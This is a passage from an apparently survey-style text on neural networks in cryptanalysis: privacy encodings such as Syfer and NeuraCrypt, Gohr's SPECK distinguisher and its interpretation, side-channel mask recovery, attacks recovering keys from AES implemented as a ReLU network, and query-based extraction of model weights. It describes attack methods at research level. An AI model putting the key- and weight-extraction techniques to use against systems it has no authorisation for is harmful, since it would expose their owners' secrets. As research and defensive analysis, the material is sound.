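|---|---|---|
| Raw X-rays | none needed | 0.86 |
| Encodings from random layers only | 1.7 | 0.84 |
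| Syfer encodings | 8,476 | 0.78 |
| Images with heavy random noise | 1,379 | 0.53 |

The trained layers greatly increased measured privacy but moderately reduced accuracy. The guesswork estimate for Syfer is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 1,971 to 20,225, and it depends on the attackers used, which were all trained networks. Yala and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attackers may do better. They also exclude attackers who can get their own images encoded.

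When the owner published the diagnosis labels in plain form, they leaked a lot, and guesswork dropped to between 36 and 80, depending on the disease. Syfer therefore also encodes the labels by putting them in a secret random order, which raised the measured guesswork to between 1,697 and 13,189.

That protection is probably much weaker than it looks. Each diagnosis had two labels, so only two orders are possible. An attacker can run the plain-label attack once for each order and alternate between the two lists of guesses. One list uses the correct order, so this at most doubles the guesswork, to between about 70 and 160. The trained attackers seem not to have learned this strategy. Nobody appears to have published a break of Syfer, but these figures give reason to doubt its security when the owner releases labels.

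### Usefulness for learning leaks structure

Carlini and colleagues suspected from the start that a network could tell NeuraCrypt's encodings apart, because networks could learn from them. Their earlier work on InstaHide includes a theorem that makes this precise. Suppose an attacker can encode images and trains 100 classifiers on the encodings, each to predict a different yes-or-no property, such as whether the picture was taken outdoors. If the properties are independent and each classifier is right 80% of the time, their answers for an encoding will match its source image on about 80 properties and an unrelated image on about 50, give or take 5. So the attacker can nearly always tell which of two images an encoding came from.

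This argument works better the more an outsider can learn from the encodings. When the encoding uses a secret key, as NeuraCrypt's does, the attacker needs some way to get chosen images encoded under that key, which makes the attack a chosen-plaintext attack.

The theorem guarantees only a distinguisher. To recover the images, the attackers of InstaHide needed many encodings of each one and a blend that they could write as equations. An encoding that replaces every X-ray with its diagnosis is useful and reveals nothing else about the patient. The argument does not apply to this encoding because it supports only one task, and because somebody must already know how to perform that task.

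Homomorphic encryption avoids this problem differently, by letting an outsider compute on ciphertexts that look random and produce a result that only the key holder can decrypt. The outsider learns nothing, not even whether the model works. Yala and colleagues estimate that this takes 100 to 10,000 times as much computation as working on unencrypted data, which is why people keep proposing schemes like InstaHide.

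### Codes meant for one receiver

Most learned encodings are meant for a particular receiver, so strangers don't need to be able to learn from them. If the receiver has a key, the argument no longer applies. The one-time pad that Coutinho and colleagues' networks learned is useful to Bob only because he has the key, which the analyst lacks. A classifier trained on the ciphertexts without the key would learn nothing.

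A code without a key is more exposed, but it doesn't have to preserve structure either. For example, two networks could agree on a random five-digit number for each of 1,000 messages. The receiver could memorize the list and read every message perfectly. Similar messages would get unrelated numbers, so methods like those used on NeuraCrypt would have nothing to compare, and 999 known pairs would not help an analyst read the last message.

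Such a codebook only works for messages used to train both networks. A receiver that can decode new messages must have learned a general rule, and an analyst with enough known pairs can try to train a decoder to learn the same rule. CycleGAN's map reader, which received a different faint pattern for each photograph, could hardly have used a codebook. Without known pairs, the analyst also needs similar messages to have similar encodings, as in the text embeddings that researchers have translated between models without matched examples. Training on a task with one receiver does not guarantee this. In CycleGAN's maps, for example, the signal for a tree seemed to depend on its surroundings.

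## Networks trained to break ciphers, and what they turned out to compute

The attacks on InstaHide and NeuraCrypt used small networks to compare images and didn't require understanding how those networks worked. Other research tries to decode the codebreaking network itself. The best-studied example is a network from 2019 that beat the conventional distinguisher for reduced versions of SPECK-32/64. People designed this cipher and published every step, so the learned encoding here is whatever the network stores about the cipher's weaknesses.

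### A network that outscored the difference table

SPECK-32/64 splits its 32-bit block into two 16-bit halves, l and r, and processes them in 22 rounds. Each round uses a 16-bit subkey k, derived from the main key:

new l = ((l rotated right by 7 bits) + r) ⊕ k

new r = (r rotated left by 2 bits) ⊕ new l

The addition discards any carry out of the top bit. It does the job that the S-box does in PRESENT.

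Gohr (2019), in *Using AI for Block Cipher Cryptanalysis*, trained networks to distinguish real from random pairs of ciphertexts produced by SPECK reduced to between five and eight rounds. The two plaintexts behind a real pair differed in one chosen bit (a hexadecimal difference of 0040 in the left half and 0000 in the right), while those behind a random pair were unrelated. The networks learned from ten million labeled pairs to output a score between 0 and 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as "real".

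The network receives the 64 bits of the two ciphertexts as a grid of four rows and 16 columns, so each column holds the four bits from one position. The first layer applies the same 32 small functions to every column. Up to ten blocks of layers then combine each column with its neighbors, and each block adds its result to its input to preserve earlier information. Three final layers turn the resulting 512 numbers into the score.

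The conventional baseline was the SPECK distinguisher from the background section, which uses a difference table for this one input difference. It classifies a pair as real if the table gives the pair's output difference a higher probability than chance would.

| Rounds | Difference table | Network |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91.1% | 92.9% |
| 6 | 75.8% | 78.8% |
| 7 | 59.1% | 61.6% |
| 8 | 51.2% | 51.4% |

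The network's lead is small but surprising, because the table lists a probability for every possible output difference. According to the notes in Gohr's code repository, *deep speck*, computing the tables takes about 300 days of processor time, and each table fills about 35 gigabytes. The network has about 100,000 weights, and for five to seven rounds it outperformed the table after a few minutes of training on a graphics card. Direct training failed for eight rounds, so Gohr started with a network trained on fewer rounds and trained it further in stages.

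Two or three percentage points make a large difference in key recovery. In an attack on nine rounds with 64 chosen pairs, the correct subkey ranked first in 35.8% of trials with the network and in 13% with the table. Gohr extended this attack by hand to 11 rounds. The extended attack took 15 minutes on average on one thread of a desktop processor, about 200 times faster than the previous record. It does not threaten the full cipher, because that has twice as many rounds.

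### More than the difference

The network beat the table, so it must have learned more than an approximation of it. Gohr checked this by XORing the same random 32-bit mask into both ciphertexts of a real pair. The mask cancels out of the difference, as a key does, so a classifier that uses only the difference has to guess whether a pair was masked. Without retraining, the network distinguished masked from unmasked pairs with 70.7% accuracy at five rounds, 60.6% at six and 55.1% at seven. Benamira and colleagues later trained networks on the difference alone. These reached 90.6%, 75.4% and 58.3% at the same round counts, slightly below the table.

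Bao, Lu and colleagues report in *More Insight on Deep Learning-aided Cryptanalysis* that the network did fail to distinguish masked pairs from real ones when the mask had the same 16-bit word a in both halves. In the last round, the round function XORs the subkey k into the left half and then XORs the left half into the right. XORing a into both halves therefore gives exactly the ciphertext that the subkey k ⊕ a would have produced. The masked pair is an ordinary real pair under a different last subkey, and the network evidently made no use of how the subkeys of different rounds are related.

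This narrows down what the network could be using. The unknown subkey makes each half of a ciphertext look random, but XORing the two halves cancels it and reveals, without a key, the right half from one round earlier, rotated by two bits. Together with the difference between the left halves, this gives 48 bits of information per ciphertext pair. Bao and colleagues showed with linear algebra that even a perfect distinguisher could use nothing else in the pair's 64 bits, as long as it ignored relations between subkeys.

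### Sorting pairs by score

Benamira and colleagues set out to learn what the network did with this information. They sorted real five-round pairs by score and compared those above 0.9 with those below 0.1. They had kept the keys, so they could decrypt any pair partway and look at its earlier states.

The output differences explained little. For each of the 1,000 most common differences among high-scoring pairs, the researchers used random numbers to build 10,000 artificial pairs with that difference. A table of differences alone would have accepted all of them, but the network typically accepted about 75%, and only about 38% for a few common differences.

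The results were much clearer one or two rounds earlier. The researchers fixed the difference at that point and encrypted fresh pairs from there under random keys. For almost all of the 1,000 differences, the network accepted 99% or 100% of the pairs. Because the researchers created these pairs instead of picking them from existing data, this is good evidence that the internal difference leads to the high score.

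They then looked for what these internal differences had in common, and found 12 of the 32 bits that were far more predictable in high-scoring pairs than in low-scoring ones. After three rounds, the expected pattern is

10?????00?????00 10?????00?????10

where 1 is a bit that differs, 0 is a bit that doesn't, and a question mark can be either. About 88% of real pairs fit it, while a random difference would fit once in 4,096 times. The network accepted 99.3% of the real pairs that fit. Since it accepted 90.4% of real pairs overall, it can have accepted only about 27% of those that didn't fit. The pattern therefore accounts for most of the network's decisions on real pairs, though not for all of them.

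Benamira and colleagues tested whether a network without the key could detect a difference from two rounds earlier. They trained a network on that task alone, and it was right 96.6% of the time.

### Where the twelve bits come from

The pattern can be worked out by hand from how carries spread in addition. In the first round, the rotation moves the single flipped bit to the top position. A carry out of that position disappears, so the difference after one round is always 8000 in both halves.

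In the second round, the flipped bit in the left half rotates down to the middle of the word, where it can cause carries. Half of the time it causes none, and the left half's new difference is 8100. With probability 1/4 a carry flips one more bit, giving 8300, and with probability 1/8 it flips two more, giving 8700. The bits just above a flipped bit are therefore unreliable, while others stay predictable. Later rotations and additions scatter the unreliable bits, but take three or four rounds to affect the whole block.

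Benamira and colleagues also used this to explain why Gohr's starting difference works better for training than one a human analyst would normally prefer. The alternative leads to a five-round outcome that is 16 times as likely as the best one available from Gohr's, but a network trained with it was only 75.9% accurate. Gohr's difference has the most predictable effect after three or four rounds, and the network seems to rely on those rounds.

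### Matching the network without one

The researchers next built a distinguisher from this explanation, using no machine learning:

1. Encrypt ten million pairs for one round fewer than the target and count how often each difference occurs, ignoring six of the 32 bits.
2. For a new pair of ciphertexts, undo the last round with each of the 4,096 possible values of the 12 relevant subkey bits.
3. Look up the resulting differences in the table and average their probabilities. If the average is higher than for random data, call the pair real.

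In the attack on the toy cipher, Heys also undid the last round for every guess, but did so to find the one correct guess. Here the average over all guesses is enough.

This distinguisher was right 93.0% of the time at five rounds, 78.8% at six and 60.3% at seven. It used the same amount of data as the network and, by the researchers' estimate, slightly less computation. It classified 97.6% of 100,000 five-round pairs the same way as the network, and 95.0% of six-round pairs. If their errors had been independent, the figures would have been about 87% and 67%.

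For five and six rounds, this largely settles what information the network exploits. If the network had found another major weakness, it should have outperformed a distinguisher that didn't use it. At seven rounds the network was still 1.3 points ahead, so the explanation may be incomplete there.

The match is weaker evidence of how the network computes its answers. Nothing in these experiments suggests that it tries 4,096 subkeys. Two near-optimal distinguishers will agree on most pairs whatever their methods, because the same pairs are hard for both.

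### Replacing the network's parts

To understand the mechanism better, Benamira and colleagues replaced the network piece by piece, starting with its final layers. They replaced these with a set of decision trees, which classify by applying a series of simple tests. At five rounds, trees that worked directly on the ciphertext bits reached only 76.3% accuracy. Trees that received the 64 numbers computed by the first of the three final layers reached 92.4%, so the network has done nearly all of the difficult computation by the end of that layer.

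The first layer had many weights in opposite pairs, which suggested that it was comparing its inputs. The researchers retrained the network with a first layer that could output only 0 or 1, so they could write each of its 32 functions as a logical formula. The change did not reduce accuracy. They then fed the network the difference between the left halves, the XOR of the two halves of each ciphertext, and the difference between those two XORs. With this input, 25 of the 32 functions did nothing, and the other seven had very short formulas. These three values contain exactly the information that Bao and colleagues' algebra later identified as usable.

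The ten middle blocks were the hardest to interpret. Benamira and colleagues guessed that these blocks act as a compressed probability table. A complete table for 64 bits would be far too large, but a network could use many small tables, each covering a few bits. To identify those bits, the researchers used standard tools to estimate how much each input bit contributes to the score, and kept the 16 or 18 most important bits for various groups of pairs. This gave about 150 selections of bits.

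For each selection, they made a table of how likely a pair is to be real, given the values of those bits. Any particular combination of 16 bits appears in random data once in 65,536 times. If it appears three times as often in real pairs, a pair with that combination has a probability of 3/(3 + 1), or 75%, of being real. Decision trees then used the 150 probabilities to classify the pair as real or random.

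The result was 92.3% accurate at five rounds and 77.9% at six, a little worse than the network but better than the full difference table. On eight rounds of SIMON, another cipher from the NSA, the same method reached 82.2% and the network 83.4%. Each number in this pipeline is the probability that a pair is real given certain bits, whereas the 512 numbers inside the network had no such interpretation.

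However, the researchers needed the trained network to find the bit selections, so they could not have built the pipeline from theory alone. Some of their figures are also inconsistent. The pipeline and the network reportedly agreed on 97.5% of five-round pairs. But the pipeline accepted 95.5% of real pairs and rejected 89.1% of random ones, while the network's rates were 90.4% and 95.4%. Two classifiers with those rates can agree on at most 94.3% of pairs. Perhaps the pipeline's two rates were swapped, or the network in the agreement test had different error rates from the one in the table. This doesn't affect the accuracies, but it makes the agreement figure weaker evidence than it looks.

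General-purpose explanation tools have been less useful without background knowledge of the cipher. In *Deep Neural Networks Aiding Cryptanalysis*, Băcuieți, Batina and Picek pruned Gohr's network and applied one such tool, LIME, but it was too weak to explain the network. Benamira and colleagues used similar tools only to choose bits. They already knew from the cipher which XORs to compute and why a probability table might help interpret them.

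### Why a quarter of the artificial pairs failed

The 2021 work did not explain why the network rejected 25% of the artificial pairs even though their output difference was common. Bao and colleagues took this as a clue that two particular bits were involved, since two random bits have any given combination a quarter of the time.

They found the explanation in the last round's addition. An analyst can recover the right half of the state from before that round, which is one of the two numbers being added. How a difference passes through an addition depends on the numbers themselves, which a difference table ignores.

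For example, suppose x and x′ differ in one bit and the cipher adds the same known number y to both. The difference spreads to the next bit if y's bit in that position differs from the incoming carry, and stops there if they are equal. On average, each happens half of the time, and a difference table would record only that average. But the incoming carry equals the next lower bit of y three times in four, so knowing these two neighboring bits of y helps predict whether the difference will spread. It stops 75% of the time when the two bits are equal and only 25% of the time when they are not.

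Bao and colleagues derived explicit rules from such effects and used them to make the difference table more accurate. Adding the rules to the neural distinguisher did not improve it, which suggests that it already used them or something equivalent. They also note that the rules are closely related to constraints that cryptanalysts had studied before. So the network outperformed the table by using a known effect that researchers had not applied to this problem.

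Whether a network learns more than differences depends on the cipher. Bao and colleagues cite a later result by Gohr and others that the same type of network uses only differences on SIMON. On a miniature version of AES, Benamira and colleagues' network also appeared to use only differences, and it was slightly less accurate than a table (61.0% against 62.3%).

### XOR sums inside the distinguisher

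More recent work analyzes the distinguisher with a method close to linear cryptanalysis. Fourier analysis of a network with binary inputs measures how strongly its output correlates with each XOR sum of input bits. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Local Constraints Behind Fourier Analysis of Neural Distinguishers for SPECK32/64*, rewrote the most strongly correlated sums in terms of the bits around the last addition. Some sums involved only differences and others also involved bit values, and specific carry conditions explained both. They then trained a network on real and false pairs with matching differences, so it could tell them apart only by their bit values. The dominant sums in that network came from conditions on borrows, the counterpart of carries in subtraction.

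This links the network to the cipher more directly than a matching accuracy does, because each strong correlation in the network's behavior has its own cause in the arithmetic. But it describes only the network's outputs, not how its layers compute them.

Features that explain a network well aren't necessarily good for attacking ciphers with more rounds. *On the Mismatch between Neural-Discovered Differential-Linear Features and Long-Round Distinguisher Construction* (Peyrin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines a known distinguisher for 18 rounds of a larger version of SPECK, which human analysts had assembled from sections of five, eight and five rounds. A network trained on the eight middle rounds revealed several bit combinations with much stronger correlations than the analysts' choice. But when the researchers extended these combinations through five more rounds, the overall correlation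 was considerably weaker than the original distinguisher's. The network's training rewarded only what worked over eight rounds. When the researchers pushed it towards combinations of few bits, the analysts' choice appeared among its candidates in 9 of 30 runs.

They also write that, to their knowledge, neural attacks have not yet clearly reached more rounds than the strongest comparable classical attacks. Neural distinguishers have improved, however. In *Rethinking Learning-based Symmetric Cryptanalysis*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) transformed the data before training and extended the neural distinguisher for SPECK-32/64 from eight rounds to nine, the first such improvement since 2019.

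Interpretation has been more clearly useful in integral cryptanalysis, in which an analyst encrypts a set of plaintexts that takes every value in some positions and looks for regularities across all the ciphertexts. *Neural-Inspired Advances in Integral Cryptanalysis* (2025) uses networks to search for such regularities. Because a network may learn a mixture of features instead of the integral property alone, the researchers translated its findings into classical form before using them. This led to a key-recovery attack on 16 rounds of one version of the cipher SKINNY, two more than the best earlier result in the same setting.

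### Finding a mask that nobody recorded

Attackers can also measure the device that runs a cipher. A chip's power consumption varies slightly with the data it handles, and *side-channel analysis* exploits such leaks. The usual target in AES, the current US encryption standard, is the S-box output S(p ⊕ k), which depends on one plaintext byte p and one key byte k. To protect this value, designers have the chip draw a random byte m, then process m and S(p ⊕ k) ⊕ m separately. Each of these *shares* is random on its own, like a one-time pad ciphertext, so an attacker has to combine leaks from both.

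Networks can learn to do so from measurements labeled only with the S-box output. In *It's Not Just a Phase*, Karayalçin, Krček and Picek (2025) investigated how, starting with the network's outputs. They had no access to the random bytes, so they could not use the usual form of activation patching, in which the analyst prepares inputs that differ in a known way.

On a public data set called CHES_CTF, the network improved in two jumps, the first between the 15th and about the 40th pass through the training data and the second between the 70th and the 85th. After the first jump, its outputs separated S-box values with many 1s from those with few. After the second, they also separated values with an odd number of 1s from those with an even number. This suggested that the chip leaks how many 1s each share contains, since those two counts are enough to make both distinctions. If both shares consist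 mostly of 1s, their XOR is mostly 0s. The XOR has an odd number of 1s exactly when one share has an odd number and the other an even number.

The researchers then looked for the directions in which the first layer's activations varied most. When they plotted the measurements along two of these directions, the points formed a grid in which odd and even values alternated about nine times, matching the nine possible counts from 0 to 8. Each direction of the grid seemed to represent one share.

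To test this, they set the activations along one direction to the edge of the grid, as if that share were all 0s. XORing with zeros changes nothing, so the network's output should now depend only on the other share, and it did. They sorted the measurements by this output and divided them in the proportions expected of random bytes, counting the lowest 1/256 as having no 1s, the next 8/256 as having one, and so on. This let them estimate the number of 1s in each measurement's mask without using any mask values, either here or in training the network.

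As a check, they compared the estimates with the raw measurements and found clear spikes in correlation at certain moments, including one they attribute to the chip loading the mask. Some correlation was inevitable because the estimates came from the same measurements, but the timing makes physical sense. Manipulating the activations gave stronger evidence, since the output changed as the hypothesis predicted.

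The method has two limits. A count of 1s does not identify a byte, since 70 of the 256 possible bytes have exactly four. The researchers also need the key to label the measurements, so they can explain an attack only after it has succeeded. The method is still useful to a laboratory that certifies chips, because it shows which operation leaks, not just that the chip fails. The researchers found similar structures on two other targets, though one leaked mostly through its lowest bits and required further analysis.

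### ALICE and the newspaper cryptogram

*ALICE* (Shen and Smith, 2025) trained a transformer to solve cryptograms, puzzles in which a secret alphabet replaces each letter with another. There are 26!, or about 4 × 10²⁶, possible alphabets. The network had 12 layers and 85 million weights and learned from encrypted quotations and their solutions. On texts of under 128 characters, it got 1.1% of characters wrong on average, compared with 7.7% for the best earlier method. On texts of fewer than about 30 characters, it often made five or more errors, but texts that short usually have more than one possible solution.

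After training on only about 1,500 different alphabets, the network could solve texts in new ones, so it must have learned a general method. Training on 1,000 was not enough. A second version had to output a one-to-one assignment of letters, which let Shen and Smith read the key directly from its last layer. This requirement raised the error rate only slightly, to 1.3%. However, the key does not show how the network found it.

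To study the network's method, Shen and Smith applied a version of the logit lens to every layer and found that the error rate fell from layer to layer. They also trained linear probes to decode each layer, then compared the decoded text with the true plaintext by counting sequences of one to eight letters. Single-letter counts matched well even in the early layers, while longer sequences matched only in later ones. They conclude that the network works much as people do, starting from letter frequencies and then forming words.

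The evidence about words is better than the evidence about frequencies. The frequency comparison ignores where letters occur, so a probe that decodes ON as NO gets a perfect score for single letters and zero for pairs. A probe could also score well on single letters by producing them in their usual English proportions, even if the layer held little information about the particular text. A passage with no E would be a better test, because a network that starts from letter frequencies should go wrong on it in the early layers. Unlike Benamira and colleagues, who did so for SPECK, Shen and Smith didn't turn their account into a working solver, so it is unclear how many of ALICE's answers it would predict.

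## AES built as a neural network, attacked with real-valued inputs

In *Deep Neural Cryptography*, Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues (2026) asked whether AES, a cipher that works on bits, stays secure when implemented as a neural network. Such a network encrypts every string of bits exactly as AES does. But because neural networks work on real numbers, it also accepts 0.3 or −7 in place of a bit, and its outputs for such inputs can reveal the key.

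Someone might build AES as a neural network so that a model can decrypt its own input, for example, or check that a prompt comes from an authorized user. The key is stored among the weights, and the attacker can send queries but can't see inside the network.

According to an early version of Shamir's talk on *Deep Neural Cryptography*, people have repeatedly tried to train networks on AES plaintexts and ciphertexts, but the networks only memorized the examples. Gerault and colleagues therefore set every weight of their AES network by hand, so its encoding is not learned. The network is still a useful test case because the attacks exploit the way networks compute, and the correct key is available to check the results.

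### Building a cipher from corners

ReLU, the operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, is enough to build all of AES. Take the function

ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1).

When its inputs are bits, the function gives 1 for 101 and 0 for the other seven inputs. If the eight inputs are the corners of a cube, the function picks out one corner. Any rule on a small number of bits can be built by adding corner functions, one for each input that should give 1. Each output bit of the AES S-box is 1 for 128 of the 256 possible inputs, so building one output bit this way takes 128 corner functions.

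Suppose an attacker can query the corner function above but doesn't know which corner it picks out. If the inputs must be bits, almost every query returns 0, and finding an n-bit corner may take about 2ⁿ queries. Real-valued inputs reduce this to n queries. In each query, the attacker takes (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and adds 3 to a different input. The three outputs are 2.5, 0 and 2.5, and a positive output means that the corner has a 1 in that position, so the corner is 101. Shamir's later slides give this difference in the number of queries as a proven exponential gap.

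### Nudging one input of an XOR

AES begins by XORing each plaintext bit x with a key bit k. The network version is

XOR(x, k) = ReLU(x − k) + ReLU(k − x),

which is simply the distance between x and k.

| Input x | Result if k = 0 | Result if k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| −0.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |

The attacker can't see these results because the rest of AES scrambles them. Changing x from 0 to 1 changes the result for either key bit, so the ciphertext changes too and the attacker learns nothing. However, checking whether the inputs 0.1 and −0.1 give equal ciphertexts usually reveals k. If k is 0, both inputs give the same result, so the ciphertexts are equal however many rounds follow. If k is 1, the results differ, and the ciphertexts usually do too.

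Shamir, who helped invent differential cryptanalysis, describes this "jitter attack" as a stronger form of it. Ordinary differential attacks lose a little of their signal in every round. In the jitter attack, the two computations become identical in the first step, so later rounds can't weaken the signal. Chu and colleagues ran a cruder test of the same kind when they added noise to CycleGAN's maps.

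Gerault and colleagues report a 100% success rate in attacking full AES-128. In a sample run in the code notes for *Deep Neural Cryptography* (2026), the attack recovered all 128 key bits with 512 pairs of inputs.

### Clipped inputs and a silent S-box

An obvious defense is to clip inputs to the range from 0 to 1. This turns −0.1 into 0, so the attacker can nudge a 0 only upward. The network can't round every input to a bit, because its output changes continuously with its input, while rounding jumps from 0 to 1.

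The attacker can then use the S-box instead. Suppose the attacker moves the bits of one plaintext byte slightly towards the middle. An S-box output bit that should be 1 changes slightly, because the input is on the slope of a corner function. An output bit that should be 0 doesn't change, provided the corner functions are steep enough to remain at zero around every other corner. If all eight output bits should be 0, none of them changes, so the ciphertext stays the same.

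Only one S-box input, 01010010, gives eight zeros. The attacker tries all 256 values of the plaintext byte until a nudge has no effect. If this happens at 11000000, the key byte is 11000000 ⊕ 01010010 = 10010010. Repeating this for all 16 bytes takes 4,096 pairs of inputs, which is the number in the code notes. An attacker limited to bits has no such test, because the AES S-box turns different inputs into different outputs.

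This reveals the first round key, which is the whole key in AES-128 but only half of it in AES-256. *Cryptanalysis of Deep Neural Cryptography* (Kim and Lee, 2026) extends the attack to the other half, the second round key. The extended attack combines the disappearing nudges with a test for collisions between ciphertexts. It needs about 2³⁹ (550 billion) queries, which would take less than three days at the 2.4 million blocks per second listed in the code notes.

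In *Assessing Geometric Security of AES Neural Realizations*, Kim (2026) reports that the attack succeeded on all 1,000 random keys tested and claims to recover the master key for all three AES key sizes. Five months later, Kim and Lee wrote that known attacks reached only the first round key. It is unclear whether anyone had attacked a neural network implementation of AES with real-valued inputs before Kim's paper.

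### A proof over the real numbers, broken by rounding

Gerault and colleagues also designed a protection that works for any cipher written as a ReLU network. It first applies a tighter step function to each input:

STEP(x) = 3 · (ReLU(x − 1/3) − ReLU(x − 2/3)).

Inputs below 1/3 become 0 and inputs above 2/3 become 1, but inputs in between remain fractions. The network therefore also computes a mask, which is 0 when all inputs are bits and at least 1 when any input is between 1/3 and 2/3. A mask of 1 or more forces all outputs to zero, and smaller values reduce them gradually. Shamir compares this to fading stage lights while the crew changes the furniture.

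If the attacker enters 0.2, the AES part receives exactly 0, and the attacker gets the normal ciphertext for 0, scaled down by a predictable amount. If the attacker enters 0.5, the output is all zeros. In both cases the attacker could have computed the output from a query with bits, so fractional inputs reveal nothing more about the key. The protection adds only 2.8% to the running time for a single block and 0.3% for a batch of 10,000.

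The proof assumes exact real numbers, but computers round. Between 256 and 512, for example, a common 16-bit format can store only multiples of 0.25. If the input is 300, then 300 − 1/3 rounds to 299.75 and 300 − 2/3 rounds to 299.25. The difference is 0.5 instead of 1/3, so STEP returns 1.5, which is not a bit. The mask doesn't help, because it only acts on inputs between 0 and 1.

In four number formats (bfloat16, float16, float32 and float64), Kim and Lee found inputs that the step function fails to turn into bits, so higher precision doesn't solve the problem. Using such an input, they recovered the key of the protected AES-128 network with 128 chosen queries, and they confirmed the attack in all four formats. Clamping every finite input to the range from 0 to 1 before it reaches the step function blocks the attack. The clamp doesn't affect the cipher or the original proof, but nobody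 has proved the whole construction secure under rounding. NeuraCrypt had a similar gap between the idealized scheme in its proof and the released version.

### Reading weights from kinks

The key bits in these networks are ordinary weights, so a method for extracting weights from queries would also extract the key. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, argued that such extraction is a form of cryptanalysis. The weights correspond to the key and the layers to the cipher's rounds, and the attacker chooses the inputs.

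The attack relies on the piecewise linear shape of a ReLU network's output. As the input moves along a straight line, the output changes at a constant rate until a neuron switches on or off. The rate then changes abruptly, by an amount that depends on the neuron's weights.

Suppose a network with two inputs and one hidden neuron computes

f(x₁, x₂) = 3 · ReLU(2x₁ − 4x₂ − 1) + 5.

The analyst knows the architecture but none of the five numbers, and can recover an equivalent formula as follows:

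1. **Locate the kink.** With x₂ at 0, the outputs for x₁ = −1, 0, 1 and 2 are 5, 5, 8 and 14. The slope is 0 on the left and 6 on the right, and the two lines meet at x₁ = 0.5. A query there returns 5, as it should if this is the only kink.
2. **Measure the change of slope in each direction.** At the point (0.5, 0), the slope changes by 6 along x₁ and by 12 along x₂. The second weight is therefore twice as large as the first, ignoring signs.
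3. **Compare the signs.** Increasing both inputs together changes the slope by 6. Weights with the same sign would give 6 + 12 = 18, while opposite signs give 12 − 6 = 6. The weights are therefore in the ratio 1 to −2.
4. **Find the constant.** The neuron's weighted sum is zero at the kink, so 0.5 + b = 0 and b = −0.5.
5. **Find the active side.** The output is flat to the left of the kink, so the neuron is active on the right, where the slope is 6.

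The result is f(x₁, x₂) = 6 · ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂ − 0.5) + 5. Its weights differ from the original ones, but it gives the same output for every input. Halving the weights going into a neuron and doubling the weight coming out doesn't change the function, so queries cannot reveal which weights the network uses. They cannot reveal the order of the neurons within a layer for the same reason.

### More neurons and more layers

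If the network has several layers, the attacker extracts the first, removes its effect by calculation, and continues with the next. The attacker can't tell in advance which layer caused a kink, but kinks from the same first-layer neuron give the same weights each time, while kinks from deeper neurons give inconsistent weights when treated as first-layer kinks. In the 2020 work, an error of about 10⁻⁶ in the first layer grew to 10⁻⁴ in the second, which could make it impossible to extract the third. The attack therefore includes a step that refines the weights.

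The active side of each neuron is also harder to find, because other neurons add slopes on both sides of the kink. In the general case, Carlini and colleagues' method has to try every combination of active sides, which means 2²⁵⁶ attempts for a layer of 256 neurons. In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023) replaced this search by changing the input so that the target neuron's sum moved a lot and the other neurons' sums moved little. The target neuron passes this change on only if it is active. A single test can give the wrong answer, so they combined the results from 200 input points per neuron.

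The attacker needs to be able to choose the inputs. Canales-Martínez and colleagues cite a 1993 result that, with only known input-output pairs, even deciding whether some three-neuron network fits the data is NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known.

### The largest networks extracted so far

Canales-Martínez and colleagues tested their method on a network with 1.2 million weights, but they determined only the neurons' signs and assumed the attacker already had the rest. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Navigating the Deep* that the existing method for finding the rest failed beyond the third layer. They fixed several of its faults and extracted networks with eight hidden layers from queries alone.

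Two papers from September 2026 describe attacks that need less information about the network. The attack in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) works without knowing the number and size of the layers. The attack in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) uses only the network's final label, such as "7" for a handwritten digit, and no scores.

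| Attack | Hidden layers | What the attackers recovered | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | 1 layer of 128 neurons (100,000 weights) | All weights | 3 million |
| Canales-Martínez and colleagues | 8 layers of 256 (1.2 million weights) | Signs only | Not comparable |
| Liu and colleagues | 8 layers of 8 (25,000 weights) | Almost all weights | 930 million |
| Shen and colleagues | 2 layers of 64 (55,000 weights) | Layer sizes and all weights | 8 million |
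| Ito and colleagues | 4 or 6 layers of 16 | Enough to match over 98% of labels | Not comparable |

Some of these successes are smaller than they look. Liu and colleagues recovered 99.9% of the weights that affect the output, but the missing ones mattered for about a quarter of the input space. Nearly 98% of the weights are in the first layer, which is the easiest to extract, so the overall percentage is a poor measure of recovery in the deeper layers. With 16 neurons per layer instead of eight, the full attack stopped at the seventh layer. Ito and colleagues measured their 98% on random noise, so that figure may not reflect how well the copy does on images of digits.

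According to *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026), the attacks also typically need precise 64-bit arithmetic and small, simple networks, and they don't work on the larger 16-bit image networks it studies. By comparison, even GPT-2 Large, an old language model, has 774 million weights. However, Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues (2026) showed in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations* that replacing ReLU with a smooth function is not a reliable defense.

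### Recording a program's internal values

An attacker who can watch the computation can recover the key without fractional inputs. White-box AES is software meant to keep its key secret even from someone who controls the computer it runs on, usually by merging the key into large, disguised lookup tables. In *Differential Computation Analysis* (2016), Bos, Hubain and colleagues broke several public examples without first working out how the tables were built. They ran each program on many plaintexts and recorded values it read from or wrote to memory. For each of the 256 guesses of a key byte, they calculated one bit of the S-box output for every plaintext, sorted the recordings into two groups by that bit, and compared the averages. The correct guess produced a clear difference at some point in the recording, because the disguised values still correlated with the real ones. Attackers use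 the same statistics on a chip's power consumption, but memory recordings contain no measurement noise.

### When nobody knows the design

All the attacks on AES relied on its published design. The attackers knew that the first step was an XOR and that only one S-box input gives eight zeros, so they could infer key bits from an unchanged ciphertext. An analyst of a learned encoding can use the same nudges to find which changes the encoder ignores, but has no published design for interpreting them. Some encoders also can't take fractional inputs, such as those that accept only text.

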